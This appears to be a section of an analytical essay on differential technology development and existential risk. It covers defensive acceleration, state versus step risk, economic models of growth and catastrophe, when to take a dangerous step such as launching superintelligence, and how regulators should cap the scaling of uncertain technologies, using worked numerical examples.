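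He offers a more charitable explanation of the double standard. A country may gain a small benefit by inventing something that does greater harm to the world. If a rival would invent it anyway, the harm happens either way and the country may as well take the benefit. But this reasoning holds only if the rival would be about as quick. If restraint delays the harm by five years and a defence arrives in three, restraint has helped. When several laboratories are within weeks of each other, the objection is nearly right, and one funder acting alone will change little.

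### Can people change the dates?

Solar power is a good example of acceleration. Sandberg reports that solar modules have become about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of the total shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level, so governments that subsidized early sales probably brought later price cuts forward. Lower prices also raise sales, though, which must explain some of the correlation. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, recommend matching policy instruments to a technology's maturity.

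The US government's pressure on the Dutch company ASML to restrict sales to China is an example of delay. ASML has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and Nielsen thinks copying its technology might take well over a decade. Sandberg reviewed bans on everything from margarine to blinding lasers and found none that was completely effective. Bans worked best where the equipment was large and visible, few people wanted the product, and one authority made the decision. They worked worst against things people could make cheaply and in secret. A pathogen made in a small laboratory would belong to this second group, so the technologies most worth delaying may be among the hardest to delay.

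Markets sometimes make technology safer without intervention. After several early crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen argues that this feedback fails when the harm is slow, is hard to measure, or falls on third parties. Deliberately reordering technologies is most useful in those cases.

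### Sorting technologies by what they do to risk

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted Bostrom's idea for research funders, regulators and companies. They offered it as one way to look for policies, not as a replacement for other kinds of oversight. They renamed it in the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

Sandbrink and colleagues sort technologies into four categories, and there are examples of each in climate change. A coal-fired power station is a risk-increasing technology. Carbon capture is a safety technology, because it modifies the power station to do less harm. A flood barrier is a defensive technology, which reduces the damage without changing the power station. Solar panels are a substitute technology, since they provide the same electricity with less risk.

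The borders between these categories are a little arbitrary. Sandberg classes airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, but an engineer might well say they modify it. The distinction is still useful because each category depends on different people. Safety technologies need the cooperation of whoever runs the dangerous technology, which can be a serious weakness. In the 1960s the US government ordered electronic locks for its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use. The armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may even have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that engineers should build safety in from the start, which is itself a rule about order. Defensive and substitute technologies can often avoid this problem because their developers don't need permission from whoever is creating the risk.

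### Defensive acceleration

An accelerationist can accept the part of this strategy that speeds up some technologies. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that technology does great good and that delay usually does harm, but he made an exception for superintelligent AI. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, according to a passage that Unchained quotes.

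Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that people should accelerate technologies that make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to central authorities. He thinks these aims support each other because democratic and decentralized societies can survive where defence is easy. Where it is hard, he expects war followed by the rule of the strongest. His examples of progress during the first year include open-source vaccines, more attention to clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts.

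The second condition separates Buterin from Bostrom, who in 2002 listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously. Buterin also complained that both accelerationists and their opponents had too many plans that trusted a small group with extreme power. But some defences, such as a missile shield or compulsory vaccination, need an authority to run them, so his two conditions will sometimes conflict. He recognizes that easy defence can also protect petty tyrants, as castles protected feudal lords, and he wants the kind that protects democratic Switzerland instead.

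Buterin is optimistic partly because later technology and policy greatly reduced problems that people had caused, including smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. But people had decades to respond to each of those problems. The record is much less reassuring about a technology whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. For that kind of technology, Buterin doesn't rely on acceleration alone. ChainCatcher reported in January 2025 that he had also proposed a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

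### Dual use

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. AI tools can pick out promising vaccine candidates and could help produce a vaccine within 100 days of a new outbreak, but the World Economic Forum (2025) warns that the same algorithms might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Even purely protective equipment can be destabilizing. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation.

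Nielsen also gives brain implants, vaccines and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as examples of technologies that are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom advises against developing forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically change the climate on their own, while other people see the field as a defence against global warming. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain implants "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. He worries that funders who rely on such intuitions will finance technologies that create new dangers, and he doubts whether the category of defensive technology is clear enough to be useful.

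Bostrom replied that "unmixed blessings are hard to come by". The strategy needs only a judgement about the net effect, and he treated developments that help both sides equally as neutral. This reply works if people can estimate the net effect, which they often can for narrow projects. An air filter that removes viruses from a classroom is of little use to a terrorist, and software that checks orders for synthetic DNA against known pathogens is mainly useful for catching misuse. A funder will therefore do better to classify individual projects than whole fields such as biotechnology or AI.

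Another reply is to design technologies that work only when used for defence, a possibility that *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises. A flood barrier already comes close to this, but software and published methods do not, because anyone who has them can alter them or put them to another use. The dual-use objection is therefore serious for general-purpose tools but weak for much of the equipment that Bostrom first listed.

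### Mistaken forecasts

When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated the work and used it to design stealth aircraft.

Substitutes can also create new risks. Manufacturers replaced the ammonia in refrigerators with CFCs, which are much less toxic, and decades later chemists discovered that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. *The low‐carbon risk society* lists twelve trade-offs between risks for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving renovation. These trade-offs don't necessarily outweigh the risks of burning coal, but they mean that a substitute expected to reduce risk overall may not do so.

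Changing the order in which technologies arrive can lower risk on average even if forecasters are sometimes wrong. If correct and mistaken changes have effects of equal size, forecasters have to be right more than half the time. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good, they have to be right more than three-quarters of the time. This is a demanding standard for a new field, and the OECD regards many effects of synthetic biology as difficult to anticipate.

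Sandberg thinks forecasts are more reliable when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical explosives before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Today, cryptographers are putting new codes in place before powerful quantum computers exist, because such machines would break most of the codes that now protect private data. They have to finish well in advance because spies can store messages today and decrypt them later.

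Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show in advance where the dangerous ones are. It could help with technologies only a few steps away. To map more distant ones, its makers would need to understand inventions that nobody has made yet, and an accurate map would also show malicious readers where the dangerous technologies are. Nielsen more modestly advises having varied, independent evaluators review each judgement regularly, which suits a strategy whose supporters can expect to be wrong fairly often.

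### Dangerous technologies that may protect against others

In 2002, Bostrom gave superintelligence as an example of a technology that should arrive early, despite its dangers. It could help people manage other technologies, above all nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. People would also have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever the order.

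In an example with invented figures, superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives (a step risk, which comes from moving to a new level of technology). Nanotechnology carries an 8 per cent risk if it comes first, but only 1 per cent if a superintelligence is already there to help. The total risk is then about 11 per cent (1 − 0.90 × 0.99) if superintelligence comes first and about 17 per cent (1 − 0.92 × 0.90) if nanotechnology does.

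The argument's weak point is its assumption that superintelligence carries the same risk "whenever it arrives". A danger that people must face eventually can still change in size. If the extra years let researchers reduce the risk from superintelligence to 3 per cent, the total with nanotechnology first would also be about 11 per cent, and Bostrom's order would have no advantage. Nielsen questions the other figure, since a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people now see work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk, although he has come to think it at least plausible that such an AI will be essential for protection.

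Judging technologies one at a time can miss how they affect each other. A dangerous invention can be worth having early if it makes several later ones safer, and it can be worth delaying a harmless invention that would supply the missing part of a weapon. Anyone who wants to build something dangerous has a reason to claim that it will make later technologies safer. People who make this argument should at least be able to name the later danger, explain how the invention would reduce it, and show that no safer technology could do the same job in time.

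### Reordering without slowing anything

Speeding up protective technologies is politically easier than delaying dangerous ones. Scientists resist funding cuts and welcome new grants, as Sandberg observes, and this is a large part of the appeal of defensive acceleration. It works best where a protective technology is neglected, so a modest sum can bring it forward by years. If the protective and dangerous technologies need the same few specialists, speeding up one will slow the other, because money can't quickly produce more specialists.

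Speeding up protection also has a limit. If no amount of money could deliver the protection in the earlier example before year 27, seven unprotected years would remain, with a risk of about 13 per cent. Sometimes the protection cannot come first, because its designers need to study what it protects against. Protective research may even bring the danger closer. Nielsen mentions the argument that some work on AI safety has plausibly hastened superintelligence. A project that brings the protection forward by three years and the danger by four makes the gap a year longer.

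In these cases somebody has to hold back the dangerous work. Sandbrink and colleagues include delaying or halting risk-increasing technologies among their options, and Buterin's version also requires holding back the technologies he fears most. A pause or a speed limit in one field can therefore change the order of arrival, provided that the protective work continues at full speed. If the rule slows both equally, both arrive later and the protection still comes second. A fixed cut-off below the dangerous technology keeps the danger away for as long as it holds, but it also rules out any protective technology above that level.

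## How speed changes the total risk

A government may be able to change how fast technologies arrive even if it cannot change their order. Suppose that the order is fixed for all technologies, dangerous or protective, and that people control only the speed. Whether going slower makes a catastrophe less likely then depends on how much of the danger comes from living with existing technologies and how much from introducing new ones.

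### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate, δ(t), is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the area under the curve of δ(t) over a period. If the hazard rate stays at 0.001 a year for a century, H is 0.1.

The probability of a catastrophe during the period is 1 − e^(−H). H itself can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. An H of 0.1 means a 9.5 per cent chance, slightly less than 10 per cent because a civilization can only be destroyed once. An H of 1 means 63 per cent, and an H of 3 means 95 per cent.

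A civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its cumulative hazard, H, stays finite. With a constant hazard rate, however small, H grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. If the hazard is 0.01 in the first century and halves every century after, H never exceeds 0.02, and the civilization has a 98 per cent chance of lasting. The hazard has to fall fast enough, because if it falls only in proportion to 1/t, H still grows without limit, though very slowly.

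### State risk, step risk and Bostrom's lever

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. For example, two centuries without a defence against asteroids carry twice the hazard of one. Step risk is the danger of moving to a new level, and it ends when the move is over. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, classes nuclear war as a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk. One invention can carry both kinds of risk, since building the first nuclear weapons was a step and their continued existence is a state risk.

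Bostrom then asks readers to imagine a lever that speeds up or slows down all large-scale technological and institutional development while everyday life goes on at its usual pace. Slowing development means that more generations live and die before the next era begins. A person worried about state risk should pull the lever towards "fast" if humanity has a realistic prospect of reaching a safer era. For step risk, the right direction depends on whether people would use extra time to prepare. Bostrom thought present state risk was low enough that a ten-year delay would add very little risk, while ten more years of preparation might make later steps considerably safer.

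His argument for delay fails if the lever slows safety research as much as everything else.

### Slowing by a factor of c

Suppose people slow development by a factor c, so that c = 2 means half the normal pace. Every level of technology then lasts c times as long. State hazard depends only on the level, so each level contributes c times as much to H.

Suppose the yearly step hazard is proportional to the pace raised to some power ζ (zeta). Slowing by a factor c divides the yearly hazard by c^ζ but makes the journey last c times as long, so it multiplies the total step hazard by c^(1−ζ).

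| Yearly hazard | ζ | Total hazard at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on pace (state risk) | 0 | Doubles |
| Rises with the square root of pace | 0.5 | Rises by 41 per cent |
| Proportional to pace | 1 | Unchanged |
| Rises with the square of pace | 2 | Halves |

Step hazard is proportional to pace if each new technology carries an independent chance of disaster. Introducing ten over ten years is then as dangerous as introducing ten in one year. The hazard rises faster than pace if new technologies are dangerous in combination. Doubling the number that arrive in a year roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so ζ is about 2. The hazard would also rise faster than pace if inspectors could not keep up. It rises more slowly than pace if one safety programme can cover many experiments.

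Let S be the total state hazard of the journey at normal pace and P the total step hazard. Slowing by a factor c gives a total hazard of H = Sc + Pc^(1−ζ). A slight slowdown from normal pace lowers H only if (ζ − 1)P is greater than S. This requires step risk to rise faster than pace, by enough that the reduction in step risk outweighs the extra state risk.

A permanent stop removes all later step risk, but the state hazard at the technology level where people stopped continues every year. Unless that hazard is zero or falls fast enough, H grows without limit.

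### An illustration

The figures in this example are invented. Crossing a dangerous period takes 100 years at normal pace, with a state hazard of 0.001 a year. The total step hazard at that pace is 0.3, spread evenly over the crossing, and it falls as 1/c (so ζ = 2). There is no hazard after the crossing.

The cumulative hazard for the whole crossing is H = 0.1c + 0.3/c, where c is the crossing time divided by the time it takes at normal pace. At normal pace H is 0.4, which means a 33.0 per cent chance of catastrophe. At half pace H is 0.35, or 29.5 per cent, and at quarter pace it is 0.475, or 37.8 per cent. Doubling the normal pace raises the chance to 47.8 per cent. The risk is lowest, at 29.3 per cent, when c is about 1.73, which is slightly faster than half pace.

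People could also stop at the halfway point. By then H is 0.2, half the normal-pace total, but it keeps growing by 0.001 a year and passes 0.4 after 200 more years. The table gives the chance that a catastrophe has happened by each date.

| Rule | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Half pace | 16.1% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
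| Quarter pace | 11.2% | 21.1% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Normal pace, then stop halfway | 22.1% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 68.3% |
| Stop at once | 9.5% | 18.1% | 33.0% | 63.2% |

Over the first century, less development means less risk, so stopping at once is safest. Over a thousand years, stopping at once and stopping halfway are both far more dangerous than any path that finishes the crossing. After the start, stopping halfway is never safer than developing at half pace, though their total risk is equal at year 200. Stopping halfway lets developers cover the first half at full speed, with twice the step risk they would face at half pace.

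A pause also adds risk unless people use it to prepare. Fifty years at the starting level would add 0.05 to H and raise the final risk at normal pace from 33.0 to 36.2 per cent. The pause would reduce the final risk only if the preparation cut the later step hazard by more than a sixth, from 0.3 to below 0.25.

The case for half pace depends heavily on the assumed value of ζ. If ζ were 1.5, the lowest possible risk would be 32.5 per cent, only slightly lower than at normal pace. If ζ were below about 1.33, any slowing would raise the total risk, even though step risk would still rise faster than pace.

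### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner have made the best-known case that faster development is usually safer in the long run. In the latest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they point out that other economists have studied the trade-off between growth and risk in settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, faster development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings more consumption and less risk.

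In a draft from a year earlier, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with state risk alone. They assume that technology keeps rising without limit, that the hazard depends only on its level, and that a change of speed affects all technologies equally. Faster development then shortens the time spent at each level. If H would otherwise be finite, a temporary acceleration lowers it. If H would otherwise be infinite, catastrophe is certain without a change of speed. A temporary acceleration doesn't change that, but a permanent one might make survival possible.

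Speeding up can still raise the hazard over the next few decades, because the world reaches more dangerous levels of technology sooner, but it cannot raise the total risk. The paper's example of the opposite case is a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangerous early years of biotechnology again.

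This model only assumes that the world will eventually become safer, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. In this second model, the hazard rises with technology and falls as the planner gives up more consumption. While people are relatively poor, they value extra consumption highly and the planner gives up none, so the hazard rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up enough to bring the hazard down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", like the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

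Long-run survival in the model depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life in any year, and the planner's spending on safety grows fast enough to keep H finite. If γ is 1 or less, a catastrophe is certain even under the planner's best policy. The paper favors a value above 1, partly because of evidence from earlier economic studies.

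Their simulation begins in 1949 and sets γ at 1.5, economic growth at 2 per cent a year and the present hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year, a figure Nicholas Stern used in 2007. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. With these settings, the dangerous period, which they call the "time of perils", would be very long, because the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year and takes about 170 years to halve.

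Their formulas also imply that some permanent speed limits would make a catastrophe certain, just as a stop would. Suppose that technology, which they measure by how much people could consume, grows in proportion to t^k instead of exponentially. With the simulation's settings, survival is possible only if k is greater than 5. A limit that allowed the same absolute advance every year would have k = 1, so it would not meet this condition. Technology would eventually pass every level, but too slowly for H to stay finite. A constant percentage growth rate, however low, avoids this problem in the model.

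#### When slowing helps

In the December 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on both the level and the pace of development. Without safety policy, speeding up raises step risk only if ζ is above 1, as in the table above. In the economist Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each new technology has a fixed chance of causing disaster, which corresponds to a ζ of exactly 1.

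A good policy raises the threshold to 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to cuts in consumption. With the simulation's values (β = 2 and γ = 1.5), ζ would have to exceed 5 before a brief burst of speed raised the total risk. The planner spends more on safety in the more dangerous years, and that spending covers everything under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like this, since it costs the same whether two laboratories or twenty are doing risky experiments, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. The authors say they have not studied step risk thoroughly.

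The threshold remains 1 until the planner starts to give up consumption, and only then does the higher threshold apply. In their simulation of state risk, the planner starts about 25 years from now, so the higher threshold would not yet apply today. They admit that it is unrealistic for the planner to do nothing until a certain date. But the result still depends on how seriously governments take the danger when people speed up technology.

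If there is no state risk, stopping is the safest choice, because people never take the later steps. This changes once there is some state risk. A passage from the December 2025 version, reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), considers step hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. A finite growth rate may then minimize total risk, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive". This matches the illustration above, where the safest pace was slower than normal but not zero. An economy growing faster than the safest rate would therefore be safer if it slowed down.

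In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the argument to AI. Someone who cares only about total risk should want faster AI development if three conditions hold: AI speeds up technology in general, the hazard does not rise much faster than the pace of technology, and policymakers balance consumption and safety well. They add that this has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate AI use or whether they should slow particular kinds of AI.

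The conclusion gives less support to unrestricted acceleration than it seems to. The paper states that it offers no case for the view it attributes to Andreessen's manifesto, that people should never give up much consumption for safety. In the paper's model, growth makes the world safer largely by bringing about severe regulation sooner.

### When to take a dangerous step

Sometimes the danger is concentrated in one step that would make everything afterwards safer. Damon Binder derived a rule for when to take such a step, using the launch of a superintelligent AI as his example. If r is the yearly hazard while people wait, and p(t) is the chance that the step succeeds if they take it at time t, they should wait while p's proportional growth per year is greater than r, and take the step when that growth equals r.

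Suppose the risk of the step falls by 10 per cent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. The best time to act is then when the step risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If it began at 50 per cent, people would wait about 39 years and face a total risk of nearly 5 per cent, including the background risk from those years. If the background hazard stays constant, they should take the step eventually, however dangerous it remains, because waiting for ever would be fatal.

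Binder points out that a single actor may want to move much sooner than humanity should. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction would accept a risk of about 9 per cent from taking the step. If a new safety technique cut that risk from 12 to 6 per cent, the government might therefore launch at once, although the world would do better to wait. Making a dangerous step safer can thus increase total risk if it leads someone to take the step too early.

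McAleese makes a similar calculation with his own rough estimates. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. Toby Ord estimates natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so a year's delay adds only about 0.0001 per cent of natural risk. Delay therefore lowers the total risk if natural disasters are the only other danger, but raises it if other technologies, such as engineered pathogens, add more than about 1 per cent a year.

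Both calculations assume that a successful superintelligence would remove nearly all later risk. If it replaced old dangers with new ones, people would lose less protection by waiting, so a longer wait could be justified. Binder's rule also omits deaths from ordinary causes during the wait, which Bostrom's 2026 timing model includes.

### The weakest premises

The case for speed depends on the hazard eventually falling. If it never does, every path that continues ends in catastrophe, and a slower path at least postpones it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that when permanent survival is impossible, acceleration can shorten a civilization's life expectancy by bringing a higher hazard sooner. They also consider a case in which no amount of spending can lower the hazard without cutting consumption itself. Catastrophe is then unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which they regard as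 another way of destroying civilization.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growing wealth will make people safe. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the cause of the worst risks, when technology plausibly drives them. He also questioned whether more spending could contain those risks and whether real governments would choose the best policy. In the 2024 draft, technology raises the hazard directly, which largely meets his first objection, but the other two still apply. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite research by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far less on preventing such disasters than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

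Rivalry is another reason why wealth might not bring safety. A critic in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the first version, argued that states build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and may do so however rich they are. This seems true of the last century's arms races, when the richest countries built the largest nuclear arsenals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that protection may never come if a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone recognizes the danger. If the decision passes to someone else by 2040, a planner's willingness to pay for safety in 2050 won't help.

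The hazard probably also depends on more than the level of technology. People may learn to live more safely with existing technology by signing treaties, dismantling weapons, improving laboratory security and building shelters. In the illustration, if the state hazard fell by 1 per cent a year after an immediate stop, H would never exceed 0.1 and the total risk would never exceed 9.5 per cent. A permanent stop would then be much safer than finishing the crossing.

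The hazard at a fixed level of technology can also rise. Existing technologies spread after research ends, and a method that only a few specialists can use today may be cheap and common in thirty years. An agreement that stops research but not production would not remove this danger. For a particular technology, whether the hazard rises or falls during a halt may matter more than how large it is at the start.

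If protection improves with time rather than with wealth, slowing technology can make a civilization safer, and stopping it can make it safer still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policies and tools get better every year, independently of technology. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where the level of technology, A, grows as (1 + t)^k. If technology stands still (k = 0), the hazard summed over all time, H, is 1 and the civilization has a 37 per cent chance of lasting. At k = 0.5, H is 2 and the chance is 14 per cent. At k = 1 or above, H is infinite and a catastrophe is certain.

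In practice, protection probably depends partly on wealth and technology and partly on time. Richer countries can afford better disease surveillance, and new technology makes it more accurate, but trust between rival states may take decades to build at any level of income. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the early version, warns that equally reasonable assumptions can easily overturn that version's conclusions. It accepts a narrower claim as robust, that people who are better off have reason to spend more on preserving their future. That doesn't establish that they will spend enough, or in time.

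### The safe stasis fallacy

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a forum post, takes its idea from the writer Lewis Anslow, who criticized the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration". The mistake is to assume that everything else will stay the same if technology does. For example, utilities burned coal instead of using nuclear power, which opponents of nuclear power did not usually want. If AI research stopped today, people would still use existing systems to produce disinformation and automate jobs.

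An older forum post, *Why safety is not safe*, argues more broadly that when a civilization faltered in the past, another could carry on, but a global civilization may have no outsiders to take over. Its author hoped that rapid progress would let people settle other planets before global civilization faltered.

It is fair to call the belief that stasis is safe a fallacy when someone compares a new danger with an imaginary world that has none. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* accepts that this does not show that stopping is more dangerous. It describes the choice as a trade-off between risks and leaves open whether people should accelerate, change the order of technologies or shut the work down. A reader of the post objected that companies can use the promise of a cleaner future product to excuse the harm they do now. The reader added that nuclear power was meant to replace a harmful source of energy,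 but AI art does not replace harmful artists. The nuclear example is therefore a good guide only where the new technology would replace something dangerous.

The better reply is that, although a permanent stop ends in catastrophe under any constant hazard above zero, this may take a very long time. At 0.1 per cent a year, H takes 400 years to reach 0.4, the total for the crossing at normal pace in the illustration. At 0.8 per cent a century, it takes 5,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sources put the danger from nature below 1 in 870,000 a year. If that were the only remaining danger, H would take about 350,000 years to reach 0.4.

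A person who cares mainly about the next century or two can therefore accept all the mathematics and still prefer a halt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. On their model, people who care most about the distant future have the strongest reason to want faster development, because only they give much weight to the state risk that builds up over thousands of years. Even they need not reject a halt of a few decades, which adds little state risk at these rates, but they would object to a permanent one.

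## What is learned by building and what is learned by waiting

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model knows how dangerous each level of technology is. Real governments and companies have to find out, and what they can learn depends on how fast technology advances. Some dangers appear only when many people use a technology, and others only after years have passed. If a society stops early, it never gets the evidence that comes from use, but if it rushes, it commits itself before it has the evidence that takes years to appear.

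Medicine has examples of harms discovered through wider use and harms discovered only with time. In 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, after trials in which about 10,000 babies received it. Doctors found that it caused a dangerous blockage of the bowel in roughly 1 baby in 10,000 only after they began giving it to hundreds of thousands, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. A trial of 10,000 would contain about one extra case, which nobody could tell apart from the cases that occur anyway. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after a worker breathes in the fibres, so exposing more workers would have done little to reveal the danger in the first few years.

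Some dangers can be detected only after many people have been exposed and enough time has passed. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women from the 1940s, and in 1971 researchers in Boston linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. About 1 in 1,000 of the daughters develop it. Following a hundred families for thirty years would probably have missed the link, as would following a million families for one year.

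### A model with both kinds of learning

Earlier economic models of regulation covered either learning by doing or learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo put both into one model. A technology is either good or bad, and at the start nobody knows which. The further a firm scales it up, the more society gains if it is good or loses if it is bad. The firm chooses the scale in each period and can never reduce it. Both scaling up and waiting at a fixed scale produce evidence about the technology. The model allows for cases like DES, in which use at a large scale over a long time reveals something that neither scale nor time could reveal alone.

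The firm always has a stronger interest in scaling up than society does, because it either bears only part of the harm from a bad technology or takes an outsized share of the gains from a good one. It also sees at least as much evidence as the regulator, and perhaps far more. The regulator doesn't know how much more, or exactly how the firm weighs gains against losses. She can tax the technology, subsidize it or forbid it beyond some scale.

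### An illustration

The figures in this example are invented. A technology is good with probability 0.7. At full scale, it yields +10 per period if it is good and −20 if it is bad. At one-tenth scale, it yields +1 or −2. Scaling is irreversible, and there are two periods, which count equally.

| Policy | What people know by period two | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | Makes no difference | 2 |
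| Never build | Makes no difference | 0 |
| One-tenth scale for ever | Makes no difference | 0.2 |
| Start at one-tenth, then decide | The truth | 6.5 |
| Start at one-tenth, then decide | Nothing new | 1.1 |
| Wait at zero, then decide | The truth | 7 |
| Wait at zero, then decide | Nothing new | 1 |

Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of being good, which gains 10 a period at full scale, and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, which loses 20. Starting at full scale is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 a period, or 2 over two periods. Starting at one-tenth is worth only 0.1 in the first period. If people then learn which kind it is, they scale up a good technology and leave a bad one at one-tenth, so the second period is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4 and the total is 6.5. Waiting at zero avoids even the small loss from a bad technology, but it works only if time alone reveals the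 truth. If starting small is certain to reveal it, waiting is better only when time alone has more than about a 92 per cent chance of revealing it.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Here, learning the truth raises the value of a small start from 1.1 to 6.5. That knowledge doesn't help people who have already gone to full scale, because they can't go back, or people under a permanent cap at one-tenth, because they can't act on good news.

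Firms face a version of this choice even when nobody else is at risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can wait, run a pilot or deploy AI fully. If the company expects much better systems soon, committing to today's systems becomes less attractive, even though AI as a whole becomes more attractive. Some firms will therefore move more slowly than any regulator would ask, particularly where a pilot teaches them skills that carry over to later systems.

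### What the first theorem proves

Suppose the firm in the illustration bears only half the harm, so that a bad technology costs it 10 a period at full scale instead of 20. Going to full scale at once is then worth 8 to the firm, and starting small is worth 7.1. So the firm goes to full scale, and society gets 2 when it could have had 6.5.

A regulator can prevent this by setting a cap of one-tenth in the first period and a cap in the second that depends on what she has learned by then. In general, she sets each period's cap at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using only her own evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no combination of taxes, subsidies and prohibitions gives society a better worst case than this moving cap. Within the limits of the model, this holds whatever the firm learns and however far its preferences differ from society's.

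The most any rule can guarantee is the outcome the regulator would get by running the technology herself, because the firm might know nothing that she doesn't. The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit always guarantees at least this much. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, the result is the one the regulator would have chosen. If the firm goes slower, it has a reason, such as private evidence that the technology may be bad. Since the firm is keener on scaling than society is, evidence that makes the firm hold back would make society want to hold back too. Going slower keeps the technology small in case worse news arrives. This gives up some gains if the technology turns out to be good, but on average society does at least as well.

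The theorem is about the worst case, so even a firm that privately discovers that its technology is wonderful must wait. The regulator can't simply take the firm's word. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why, using an earlier model in which people learn only by developing the technology. If the regulator relies on a tax that rises in proportion to the work, months without bad news may leave the firm just confident enough to continue at each point, although society would stop on the same evidence. Under some ways of learning, this "weak optimism" can cause losses that have no limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the pattern is natural when the harm is rare and extreme, like a pandemic or a market crash, because every year without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

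In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, a regulator should set a fixed quota if she learns nothing, and otherwise adjust it as her own beliefs change. This is the clearest statement in this literature of when a fixed cut-off is the right rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo present the fixed quota as a benchmark for the short run, when firms learn faster than regulators can respond, and write that holding up progress for ever "would be a different kind of tragedy". The quota should depend only on what the regulator knows, so a government can safely allow faster progress if it first pays for better inspectors.

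### A rule that needs no promise

A regulator may announce a sensible rule and later have good reason to abandon it. If the firm can foresee this, the rule has much less effect on its behavior. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

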